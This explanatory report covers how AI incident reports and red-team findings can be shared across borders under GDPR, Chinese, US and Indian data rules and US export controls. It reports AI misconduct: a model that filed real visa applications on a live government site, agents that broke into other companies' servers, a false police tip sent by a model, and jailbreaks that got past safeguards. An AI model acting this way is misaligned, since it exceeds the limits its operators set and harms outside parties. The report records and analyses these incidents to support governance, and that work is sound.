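# Sharing AI incident reports and red-team findings across borders when the data are restricted

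## What is shared, between whom, and what stands in the way

AI incident reports and red-team results record how AI systems fail. The people who hold them often need to send them to another country. A researcher may need to send them to the company that built the model, a company to a foreign regulator, or one government's testers to another's. Privacy law, data-localisation rules, export controls and security classification limit what they may send. In this report, a *finding* is anything a person has learned about how an AI system fails, whether from an accident, a close call or a deliberate test.

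### Kinds of finding

An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm or exceeded its limits. In July 2026, for example, a model built by the US developer Anthropic sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that Anthropic did not notice the tip until late September and told the police in early October.

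A *near miss* is an event that could have become an incident but caused no serious harm. Anthropic had assigned another model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them.

*Red-teaming* means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon identified a potential *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, for Anthropic's model Fable. An older case is better documented. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), from the CERT Coordination Center, a US body that coordinates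 reports of software flaws, covers two jailbreaks that worked, in almost the same wording, on services from American, Chinese and French companies.

An *evaluation result* is what a test showed about a model's abilities or safeguards. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites one from June 2026, when University of Toronto researchers demonstrated that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads from device to device.

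Official definitions differ from these plain ones and from each other, so the visa applications can be classified in several ways. Judged by harm, they were a near miss. Hoefer reads them as a "control incident", a term the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) define in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's term for advanced AI.) In a control incident, an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set, whether or not those actions affect anyone outside the company. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) gives the definition used by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. That definition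 requires actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a "hazard", and the visa applications would be a hazard at most.

Definitions differ in other ways too. NIST, NSA and CISA exclude actions that an attacker brought about, for instance by planting hidden instructions in material the model reads. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 400 people, covers attacks on AI systems as well as misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents but leave out flaws, because a flaw is a condition of the system rather than an event. They found no consensus definition as of July 2025, and the later American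 documents have added definitions without creating a consensus. Three recipients may therefore each understand "near miss" differently if the sender writes nothing more. It is safer to state what the system did, whose limits it crossed and who, if anyone, was harmed.

### The parts of a finding

A typical finding has several parts, and different laws apply to different parts. The table lists the usual parts and the restrictions a sender should check first.

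| Part | What it contains | Restrictions to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | What happened, when, and to which system | Usually few, unless the event itself is secret |
| Severity | How bad the event was, or could have been | Few, though a court may treat it as an admission |
| Prompts and transcripts | What users typed and what the model answered | Privacy law and data localisation; export controls if an answer contains controlled technical information |
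| System logs | Each action with its time, account and machine | Privacy law, data localisation, trade secrets |
| Exploit code | A working program that reproduces the failure | Export controls |
| Model access | An account, special permissions, or the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Export controls, trade secrets |
| Test scores | How often the model failed or succeeded | Trade secrets; classification if the test concerns weapons or cyberattacks |
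| The test itself | Questions, tasks and scoring rules | Classification, export controls, trade secrets |

Whether a finding may leave the country usually depends on the form in which it is shared. A transcript full of users' names may have to stay where it is, while a summary of the same event may be sent abroad the same day.

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, an early proposal for routine reporting, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) divide the information in reports for commercial rather than legal reasons. A safety incident report would describe the hazardous use but omit the model's architecture, training methods, computing power and data. Only governments would receive details of how a developer builds its models, while other developers and independent experts would also receive information about risks, harms and safeguards. Kolt and colleagues concede that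 the line is hard to draw, because a new technique for controlling a model is both a safeguard and a commercial asset.

A standard form helps with the content of a report, but it doesn't change the law or remove any of the restrictions in the table. The OECD framework reduces 88 possible criteria to 29, seven of them mandatory, so that countries can compare reports. Perset and colleagues expect it to ease exchange between jurisdictions, but "without prejudice to privacy, intellectual property, or security laws".

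### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities, although people often use "sharing" and "reporting" interchangeably. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

*Information sharing* is a continuing, usually voluntary exchange in several directions, meant to help participants learn from incidents and prevent them. *Incident reporting* is a one-way formal notice to an authority, typically from a company to a government, after an event has met set criteria. A law or an agreement usually requires it. *Incident response* is the work of containing an incident and recovering from it in real time, mostly by the developer's own staff. One event can call for all three. A developer whose agent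 has entered another company's servers has to stop the agent, notify whichever authorities the law names, and perhaps warn competitors whose agents might do the same.

The distinction matters because one activity can undermine another. The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies would share less about weaknesses with a forum of fellow developers if doing so triggered a legal duty to report them. It therefore wants narrow reporting duties and would leave most near misses to voluntary channels. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, disagrees. Its *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026) recommends that mandatory regimes include near misses, because existing rules can miss serious safety failures altogether. The Forum's members are the companies that would bear the new duty, which is a reason to discount its preference somewhat, but its point about incentives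 has independent support. Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine safety-critical American industries and found that systems which pursue both learning and accountability are rare, since the two goals tend to call for opposite designs. A voluntary scheme aimed at learning fails if its users expect to be fined. Wei and Heim suggest that a country with both goals may need separate systems.

The Forum runs one such system for learning. In March 2025 its members agreed to exchange three types of information: flaws, including jailbreaks; threats to the models; and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use this information only for listed safety and security purposes. All six members are American companies or are owned by one, so the agreement does not cover the Chinese and French developers whose services the 2025 jailbreaks also affected.

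### Who sends and who receives

Independent researchers discover flaws from outside, developers find them in their own tests and logs, and government testers find failures too. Companies harmed by an AI system know things about the damage that its developer may not, as Hugging Face did when OpenAI agents broke into it. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents through all four routes, although several jurisdictions already had mandatory reporting.

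Aviation suggests why it helps to collect reports from more than one kind of sender. Wei and Heim cite research estimating that the US aviation regulator's reporting systems captured 91% of aircraft collisions with birds and other wildlife. Most reports came through one main channel, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added detail to another 7%. Knowledge of AI failures is probably more scattered, since a developer, a firm that builds a product on the model and a user may each know about a different part of a failure.

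Among the recipients, developers can fix the model, regulators can enforce the law, and security agencies such as the NSA look for threats to the state. Safety institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are government bodies that test advanced AI models. CAISI seems to be the centre that the October 2026 guidance calls CAISSI. Some of the institutes also exchange results through an international network. Most of these bodies both send and receive information, but they differ in what they can safely hold. Kolt and colleagues say a government recipient needs the means to protect sensitive information, the skill to understand it, the authority to act on it, and independence. A regulator may have the authority but lack secure systems, which gives the sender a reason to share less with it.

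The holder of a finding still has wide discretion over whether anyone abroad hears of it. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies decide how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out of its bounds, though governments are demanding change. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to coordinate with affected parties, notify government and share information publicly, but the advice is voluntary. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, found a similar gap between governments, with no working criteria for deciding when an incident can no longer be handled by one country.

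### Why borders matter, and the case against sharing widely

One reason to share across borders is that a company builds a model in one country and people use it in many. The engineers who could fix a failure, the users it hurts and the officials responsible for those users may therefore live under three different legal systems. The second reason is that flaws recur. If the people who found the 2025 jailbreaks had told only one developer, users of the other affected services would have stayed exposed. In the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents had got into another company's systems during a test, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed, Matias and Zhang report. This is good evidence for sharing, because other companies evidently learned from the news what to look for in their own records. It also suggests that a short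 description can provide much of the benefit of sharing, without logs or code.

There are three serious objections to this. A detailed finding can help attackers. The CERT Coordination Center rated its two jailbreaks as low in severity on their own, but warned that a motivated attacker could use them to obtain instructions for weapons, phishing emails or malicious software. Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, and Kolt and colleagues add that intended recipients may themselves misuse the material. Sharing can also endanger bystanders. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers the sensitive form, leaves the affected organisations unnamed and gives less detail than it otherwise would have, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Anthropic notified each government agency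 involved and briefed the White House, but readers elsewhere got only the less detailed account.

Sharing can also help rivals, because logs and descriptions of new capabilities reveal how a developer works. A company that discloses while its competitors do not bears this disadvantage alone. Kolt and colleagues propose a reciprocal system in which only developers that contribute findings would receive them. This addresses free-riding, but it would also exclude a small foreign developer that has the flaw described in the findings but nothing yet to contribute.

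The third objection is that wide sharing discourages candour. A frank report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that this information is as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent a repetition. A company that expects its reports to circulate may therefore write vaguer ones. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose results could also deter some developers from testing rigorously.

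The first two objections apply mainly to sending everything to everyone, and sending a narrower report to a careful recipient largely addresses them. Candour is harder to protect, because even a single recipient can deter the sender if it has the power to impose a fine. GovAI therefore proposes trials of safe harbours, which are promises not to punish those who report in good faith for what their reports reveal.

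### Four legal barriers

Even when sender and recipient agree that a finding should travel, the law may hold back part of it.

**Privacy law** governs what anyone may do with information about identifiable people, and in many countries it sets conditions on sending that information abroad. It can apply to a transcript where a user mentions a patient or a colleague, even if the sender cares only about the model's reply.

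**Data localisation** is a legal duty to keep certain data inside a country, or to get permission before sending them out. The duty can cover data that do not identify anyone, so removing the names from a log does not always lift the restriction.

**Export controls** require a government licence before certain goods, software or technical information may go to certain destinations or people. US law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's home country (a *deemed export*). The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also covered foreign persons in the United States, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

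**Security classification** lets a government restrict information to people it has cleared. Under the rule of *originator control*, a state that receives classified information from another may not pass it on without the supplier's consent, even to a developer whose model has the flaw the information describes.

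## Personal data in transcripts and logs: privacy and data-localisation law

Transcripts and logs usually contain a lot of personal data, so privacy law is the barrier senders will meet most often. It is also the easiest to avoid, because it does not restrict a finding that contains no personal data, although a localisation rule still might. The sender's first step is therefore to check whether the finding contains any. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has the most developed rules on this, and many other countries have borrowed from them.

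### Which parts are about people

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Someone is identifiable if the holder of the data, or anyone else, could work out who that person is by means they are reasonably likely to use. A transcript can therefore identify a user without naming her, for example if she tells a chatbot that she is the only midwife on a particular island.

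*User conversations* can contain personal data about the people users mention as well as the users themselves. Talus (2026), who chairs the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of Europe's privacy regulators, made this point about search queries, which resemble prompts. When the European Commission was deciding how Google must share search data with rivals, Talus told it that the GDPR still applies fully to other individuals in the data after the person who searched has been anonymised. Likewise, deleting the account holder's name from a transcript does not protect the patient or colleague the account holder asked about.

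*Account identifiers* include email addresses, device numbers and the codes a developer assigns to its users. Such a code is personal data for a developer that can look up the account, even though the code looks anonymous.

*IP addresses*, the numbers that computers use to find each other online, usually count as personal data too. *Risks to Cybersecurity from Data Localization, Organized by Techniques, Tactics, and Procedures* (Swire, Kennedy-Mayo and colleagues, 2023) describes how European regulators ruled Google Analytics, a tool for measuring web traffic, unlawful on European sites simply because it might send visitors' IP addresses to the United States. A cloud server's address may not relate to any person, so a log of an AI agent moving between data centres can contain little personal data until the agent gets into somebody's account.

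*Memorised data* are easy to overlook. Models sometimes repeat parts of their training material, and a red-teamer may get one to print a real person's phone number. The transcript then contains that person's personal data, even if they have never used the system. A false statement about a real, named person is also personal data. The report can usually describe such an output ("a private individual's home address, which we confirmed was correct") without reproducing it.

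Which of these details to share depends on what the recipient needs. To fix a jailbreak, a developer needs the prompt, the model version and perhaps the time, but it needs the account identifier only if it has to investigate the account. People can most easily report their own conversations, because the GDPR's export rules don't apply when someone sends their own data abroad on their own initiative.

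### Pseudonymised transcripts after *EDPS v SRB*

Many senders replace names with codes and keep the key, which the GDPR calls pseudonymisation. In September 2025 the EU's highest court ruled on the legal effect of doing this. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It passed some of the comments to the auditor Deloitte, with codes in place of names, without first telling the people who had written them. Some of those people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions.

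The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) contains three holdings that matter for transcripts. First, personal opinions are so closely linked to their author that they relate to that person without any further analysis of their content or purpose. Prompts often contain such opinions. Second, coded data are not personal data for everyone in all cases, because coding may effectively prevent a recipient from identifying anyone. Third, the duty to tell people who the recipients of their data will be depends on what the sender can identify at the time of collection. The Single Resolution Board (SRB) therefore had to tell its commenters that Deloitte would receive their data, whether or not Deloitte could identify any of them.

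A foreign safety institute that receives coded transcripts, without the key or any other realistic way to identify the users, may therefore hold no personal data. The sender still holds personal data and must have told its users about such recipients. The Court did not decide whether data-export rules apply when only the sender can identify people, so a careful sender assumes they apply.

The ruling helps much less when the recipient is the model's developer, because a developer that keeps its users' conversations can search them for the text of a coded transcript and find the user's account in seconds.

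Under the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation, which follow the Court, the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another (Chatzitheodorou, 2026, *It's all 'relative'*). Comments on the draft closed on 30 October 2026. The Commission has also proposed narrowing the GDPR's definition of personal data, but the member states agreed in October to keep the existing one (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Parliament had not settled its position, so the existing definition still applies.

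The case is stronger if the recipient promises by contract not to identify anyone. The EDPB accepted anonymisation backed by contract for Google's click data even though it called those data highly unique, according to Rijo (2026), in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says*. Relying on this precedent would be unwise, because Talus stressed that the measures were specific to one legal setting and might not be enough elsewhere.

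### What 99% redaction leaves behind

Suppose a European company wants to send an American safety institute 5,000 transcripts in which a model gave dangerous advice. Each transcript contains two identifiers, a name and an email address, and the company's redaction tool catches 99% of them. About 100 of the 10,000 identifiers therefore remain. If the tool's misses are random, these are spread over nearly 100 transcripts, or about one in fifty.

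A spot check of 100 randomly chosen redacted transcripts has about a 13% chance of missing the problem. The tool would have to catch more than 99.99% of identifiers for fewer than one to survive on average. Adding a second tool with the same success rate would achieve about that if the two tools' mistakes were unrelated, but both are likely to miss the same unusual names.

The GDPR has no exemption for data in which only a small percentage of identifiers remain. A first name such as "Maria" may identify nobody, but a full email address will often identify its owner to any reader, so the company can't rely on *EDPS v SRB*. Transcripts with remaining identifiers are personal data, and since the company doesn't know which transcripts these are, it has to treat all 5,000 as personal data. If a conversation concerns illness, a remaining name makes the transcript health data, which is subject to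 stricter rules.

Redaction was still worth doing because it cut the number of directly named people from 5,000 to about 100, which counts in the company's favour at the next stage. Labelling the file "anonymous" would be a mistake, though. *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* (Hennis, 2026) reports that Italy fined IQVIA €7 million over supposedly anonymised data that were not anonymous. If the institute mainly needs to understand the failure, the company could send twenty transcripts that a person has read in full, plus counts for the rest.

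### A legal basis for sharing

An organisation needs a legal basis to share personal data, even with a recipient in the same country. If the recipient is outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the organisation needs a transfer route as well as a legal basis.

For a private company, the usual legal basis is legitimate interests, under Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) list three conditions that must all hold: the sender or someone else pursues a legitimate interest, the use of personal data is necessary for that interest, and the interests or rights of the people concerned do not override it.

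A sender can usually show a legitimate interest in sharing the data. Recital 49 of the GDPR, part of its explanatory preamble, recognises network and information security as a legitimate interest, to the extent that the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. A report on an agent that breaks into servers fits that description well, but one on a chatbot that encourages self-harm fits poorly, so the sender would have to argue separately that safety is a legitimate interest, which shouldn't be hard.

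A sender is more likely to fail the necessity test. If the developer could fix the flaw from the prompt alone, sending the username was unnecessary. The balancing test considers what people would reasonably expect, and someone who asked a chatbot about an illness would hardly expect a foreign government to read the conversation. The sender should write down its reasoning before sending the data, though a page may be enough for a single warning.

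Legitimate interests alone are not a sufficient basis for processing data about health, sexuality, religion or political opinions, which also requires one of the exceptions in Article 9 of the GDPR, such as explicit consent. Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interests for their official tasks and need a basis in law instead. A reporting duty under American law doesn't count as a "legal obligation" under the GDPR, because the obligation must come from EU or member-state law. If the incident itself exposed personal data, breach-notification deadlines apply separately.

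### A route out of Europe

The GDPR offers several ways to transfer personal data abroad. Letting someone abroad view the data remotely generally counts as a transfer too. The GDPR sets no timetable for using these options, so the times below are rough estimates.

| Route | What the sender must do | Likely time | Use for an urgent warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy decision (Article 45) | Check that the decision covers this recipient | Minutes to hours | Best, where available |
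| Standard contractual clauses (Article 46) | Sign the Commission's text, assess the law of the destination, add safeguards if needed | Days to weeks the first time, little afterwards | Good if signed in advance |
| Explicit consent (Article 49) | Explain the risks to each person and obtain agreement | Hours for one person | Good for a single user's conversation |
| Compelling legitimate interests (Article 49) | Show that no other route works, limit the data, tell the regulator and the people concerned | Hours to days | Last resort |

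The European Commission issues an adequacy decision when it finds that a country, sector or organisation protects personal data to a standard "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, a phrase quoted in Bird & Bird's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge*. Britain, Japan and South Korea have such decisions. A sender can rely on one immediately, but should check its scope first, because some cover only certain recipients.

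Standard contractual clauses can be used to transfer personal data to almost any country. No regulator has to approve them, but the parties may not weaken the text, and the sender must check whether surveillance law at the destination would prevent the recipient from keeping the promises in it. This check takes up most of the time needed to put the clauses in place, so two organisations that expect to exchange findings should complete it and sign before an incident occurs.

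Article 49 is for exceptional cases. Its public-interest exception covers only interests that EU or member-state law recognises, and a general appeal to AI safety may not qualify. The exception for compelling legitimate interests covers only transfers that are not repetitive and concern a limited number of people. The EDPB's 2018 guidelines give the example of a company protecting its systems from serious, immediate harm. This exception could cover one warning about an attack in progress, but not a monthly exchange of transcripts. Public authorities cannot use this exception when exercising their official powers.

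An urgent warning should normally go out without personal data, so that it needs none of these routes. The transcripts can follow if the recipient still needs them. Leaving them out does little harm when a few sentences are enough for the recipient to start looking, as in the summer of 2026, when developers searched their own records after OpenAI's disclosure.

### The EU-US Data Privacy Framework

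Most leading developers are American, so the EU's adequacy decision for the United States, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, is important. It covers only organisations that have joined, of which there were more than 3,700 in November 2026 (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). Only organisations under the authority of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or the Department of Transportation may join, which excludes CAISI and, usually, universities and charities. The redacted transcripts in the example above would therefore need another route. Standard clauses may not provide one, since US federal agencies have been reluctant to sign contracts that submit them to European courts.

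The EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework remains in force but may not last. The Court of Justice struck down its two predecessors, in 2015 and 2020, because American surveillance practices did not meet EU standards (WilmerHale, *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*, 2025). A lower EU court upheld the present version in September 2025. The French politician Philippe Latombe has appealed, and the Court of Justice has not yet ruled.

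On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may remove FTC commissioners without cause. This created a new problem because EU treaty law requires independent supervision of data protection. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, the Austrian campaign group noyb counts 259 places where the Commission's decision relies on the FTC's independence, and it wants the Commission to withdraw the decision. In July the EDPB asked for a review. Duball reports that at a conference in November, officials from both sides said they were confident in the Framework, and the Commission's representative said the judgment does not affect other transfer tools.

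It would be reasonable to use the Framework today and keep signed clauses in reserve, because the Court allowed no grace period in 2020. The clauses would not lapse automatically with the Framework, though they are also vulnerable because they require the sender to assess American surveillance law.

### China

Sharing data in a way that complies with the GDPR may still be illegal in other countries. *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance* (Chin, Raho and colleagues, 2025) compares rules on cross-border data in China, South Korea, Singapore and Britain, and notes that even "privacy" and "security" have no universally accepted definitions.

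China's Personal Information Protection Law provides three routes for exporting personal data: a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China, a standard contract filed with the authorities, or certification. Under rules from March 2024, an ordinary company needs none of these if it exports non-sensitive data on fewer than 100,000 people in a calendar year. It needs the contract or certification if it exports non-sensitive data on 100,000 to one million people, or sensitive data on fewer than 10,000. Above those levels it needs the security assessment, which officially takes up to 45 working days after acceptance but can take longer.

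The 5,000 transcripts would therefore be exempt if they contained nothing sensitive and the company had exported little else that year. If they contained medical details, the company would need a contract or certification. An exempt exporter must still inform the people concerned, assess the effect on them and, in many cases, obtain separate consent. Transfers needed to protect someone's life, health or property in an emergency are also exempt, and this exemption best suits an urgent warning.

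Two further restrictions apply even to findings that mention nobody. "Important data", roughly data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety, need a security assessment at any volume. The 2024 rules, however, let companies assume that their data are not "important" unless an authority has told them or publicly announced that they are.

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body without official approval. The ban has no minimum quantity, so it covers even a single log. Fines start at 100,000 yuan and can reach 5 million yuan in serious cases.

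The effect of Article 36 therefore depends on who receives the finding. A foreign developer is not a law-enforcement body, so a Chinese company may send it a log under the ordinary export rules. The EU's AI Office plausibly is such a body, since it can fine companies under the AI Act. CAISI probably isn't, because it tests models but doesn't enforce any law. The law does not define the term, so a Chinese company in doubt has good reason to ask first or to share nothing. Separate rules cover software vulnerabilities.

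### The American bulk-data rule, and logs in India

The United States long had no general limit on exporting personal data. Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule, 28 CFR Part 202, has restricted access to bulk sensitive data on Americans by China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, and by people and companies with close ties to them. Additional audit and due-diligence duties took effect in October 2025.

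Data count as "bulk" when they exceed any of these totals over twelve months:

- human genomic data on 100 people
- other biological data of this type, such as protein profiles, on 1,000 people
- biometric identifiers, such as voiceprints, of 1,000 people
- precise location data from 1,000 devices
- health or financial data on 10,000 people
- linked identifiers, such as a name with an IP address, for 100,000 people

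The American rule applies to data even if they have been anonymised or encrypted. The GDPR does not cover truly anonymised data, so a file that is safe to send under the GDPR may still count towards an American threshold.

The rule covers only commercial dealings: selling or licensing data, and vendor, employment and investment agreements. It could well apply to an American developer that hires a Beijing firm to analyse its users' medical conversations. If the developer instead warns a Chinese developer about a jailbreak free of charge and attaches fifty transcripts, it is below every threshold and probably outside the rule's scope. The risk is that a cautious legal department refuses both simply because they involve China.

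India regulates where logs are kept, whether or not they identify anyone. In April 2022 its computer emergency response team, CERT-In, ordered companies to keep 180 days of system logs within Indian jurisdiction. It later explained that companies may also store logs abroad if they can produce them for the agency within a reasonable time, so the order need not stop foreign engineers from investigating. A localisation duty may require only that the authorities can obtain the data, and the sender should check whether its duty goes further before refusing to share.

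The Chinese, American and Indian details are all set out in regulations or official directions, which governments can change faster than statutes, so they are worth rechecking on the day the data are shared.

### Do these laws weaken defence?

In the Cross-Border Data Forum's *AI Such as Mythos Preview Raises the Urgency of Cross-Border Flows* (May 2026), Peter Swire, a professor of law and cybersecurity at Georgia Tech, cites industry figures for the average time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed attack that uses it. That average fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23.2 days in 2025 and about 20 hours in 2026. Swire argues that defenders who must wait for legal clearance face attackers who ignore the law. He proposes that governments impose no new limits on sharing security data and, where necessary, create a safe harbour or an exception for it.

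Swire relies partly on a study he wrote with five colleagues, three of them from the security company CrowdStrike (Swire, Kennedy-Mayo and colleagues, 2024). The study appeared in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* under the same title as its 2023 draft. It is best known for finding that halving a defender's sensors more than doubles the time to detect an attack.

In the draft's example, an attacker tries 100 million internet addresses at one a minute, and the defender protects 100,000 of them. The alarm sounds when the attacker reaches the first protected address, so each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of detection. The chance of detection after *n* attempts is about 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which reaches 80% after some 1,600 attempts, or 27 hours. A localisation law then splits the defender's network into two isolated halves. Each half has a one-in-two-thousand chance per attempt and needs 55 hours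 to reach 80%, according to the draft, though its formula gives closer to 54.

The arithmetic is sound, but the doubling follows directly from the assumption that the two halves share no information. Together they have as many sensors as before, so the probability that at least one half detects the attack within 27 hours is still 80%. If that half can then send the other a description of the flaw without anyone's personal data, most of the delay disappears. Few privacy laws prohibit all sharing, as the model assumes, so the result is a stronger argument against localisation rules that cover all security data than against the GDPR.

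Swire's other examples are harder to answer. To trace an intruder through a company with offices on two continents, investigators must follow usernames and addresses from one continent to the other, and Swire and colleagues found no effective substitute for those details in red-teaming. Investigators would have the same difficulty establishing which accounts an AI agent took over.

Privacy advocates defend the restrictions on exports. According to noyb, the EU imposes them so that nobody can escape its privacy rules by sending data abroad. The Court of Justice annulled two agreements because Europeans had no adequate remedy against American surveillance. The same concern applies when data are shared for security. In the Court's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised that a Belgian law on keeping communications data, partly for network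 security, went beyond what was necessary. His opinion does not bind the judges and concerns storage rather than sharing, but he applied the same test of strict necessity that a sender of transcripts faces. Swire and colleagues doubt that foreign governments have much interest in most security data. That is plausible for a list of suspicious IP addresses, but much less so for people's private conversations with a chatbot.

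The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a think tank usually sceptical of regulation, draws a sensible distinction in its comments to NIST on AI agents. It argues that limits on low-detail security signals, such as error codes and records of which tools an agent called, mostly add cost, while limits on capturing more content than security requires, or on reusing it to monitor employees, protect people. Under the same distinction, most logs of findings could be shared across borders after some cleaning, but most transcripts would stay in their home country.

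The evidence that these laws have obstructed security work is weaker than the argument suggests. Swire and colleagues document the Google Analytics rulings and an order by Portugal's privacy regulator that made a government agency stop using the American security company Cloudflare. These decisions caused real losses of service, but none concerned a report about an AI system. The Cybersecurity Law Report's *Data Localization* adds testimony from corporate security chiefs that localisation has weakened their threat monitoring. This first-hand evidence is useful, but it doesn't include a measurement of the effect.

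Much of the remaining evidence is prediction. Swire and colleagues compared 14 standard categories of security controls with the laws and concluded that localisation would harm 13 of them, but they did not observe companies. ICLE itself says that privacy and communications laws rarely prohibit security monitoring outright, and that companies do less of it because they are uncertain about those laws. If the same is true of sharing, the usual obstacle is slow legal review that ends in approval. A company that says privacy law kept it from warning a foreign developer should therefore be able to name the provision and explain why it could not have sent a warning without the transcripts.

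## Export controls on models, exploits and technical findings

A finding that mentions no people may still contain information that a government restricts for export. Whether export law applies depends on the finding's technical content and on who receives it, sometimes including the recipient's nationality. Most descriptions of AI failures raise no problem. Difficulties arise with technical details about weapons and hacking tools and, since June 2026, with access to the model itself.

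American export controls apply to more frontier models than any other jurisdiction's. The main ones are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers.

### Five questions in American law

*Is it technology or software?* The EAR cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use a particular item. They do not cover services, according to BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022). A warning that a model will write convincing phishing emails does not count as technology, because nobody needs it to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so the sender needs no further checks under the EAR.

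Published material falls outside the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and so do the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* makes publication status an early check, since anything outside the EAR needs no licence under them. An author may also send an unpublished manuscript to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers or the organisers of an open conference. Private disclosure to a developer is less clearly covered. A researcher who plans to publish once the developer has fixed the flaw has a stronger case than one who has promised never to publish.

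The Commerce Control List covers tools that generate, control or deliver "intrusion software", as well as the know-how for developing it. Intrusion software is software that evades or defeats a computer's protections to extract data or run an attacker's instructions. The list does not cover intrusion software itself, so a sender can usually export a working exploit more freely than a manual for writing one. Separate munitions rules may apply to military exploits.

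No export control entry now specifically lists model weights. In January 2025, BIS added an entry for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but in May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally deleted the entry on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

A licence exception called ACE lets exporters send the listed hacking tools and know-how to private recipients in most countries without applying for a licence. It excludes embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea, and most government bodies in a longer list of countries that includes China and Russia. Private recipients in China and Russia qualify only in certain cases, for example if they are fixing a flaw. An exporter can't use ACE if it has reason to know that someone will use the item to break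 into systems without their owners' permission.

BIS can send a company a private "is informed" letter saying that a particular export now needs a licence, even if the item appears on no control list. The letter takes effect at once, without public consultation. BIS previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). There is no public register of these letters, so a foreign tester who wants to be certain whether one applies has to ask the developer.

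### Deemed exports inside a red team

A deemed export happens without anything leaving the building. BIS treats the export as going to the country where the recipient most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. Showing a colleague a document or describing its contents aloud can count as a release. BIS's *Deemed exports* explains that the rule does not apply to naturalised Americans or US permanent residents.

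Suppose a company in Seattle has a red team of five: an American, an Indian citizen with US permanent residence, and citizens of Britain, China and Iran on work visas. They get a model to help break into a common operating system, and they write two documents. One is a one-page warning that names the model, the safeguard that failed and the likely harm. The other is a technical note on how to develop more intrusion software of the same kind.

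All five team members may read the warning, and the American and the Indian may also read the technical note. Showing the note to the other three is a deemed export of listed know-how, which by default requires a licence for every country except Canada. ACE removes that requirement for the British team member, and also for the Chinese one, because BIS does not apply its restriction on private recipients in China to deemed exports. ACE does not cover the Iranian team member, who may read the note only if her job includes fixing the flaw, since a separate exclusion then applies.

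If the Chinese team member opens the same note while visiting Shanghai, however, that is an ordinary export to China, and ACE covers it only if it serves to fix a vulnerability or respond to an incident. ACE does not cover biology, so if the note contains instructions for producing a controlled toxin, the company might need licences for all three visa holders, unless the information is already public. The company can avoid most of these problems by keeping dangerous model outputs in a separate file that only the people who need them can open.

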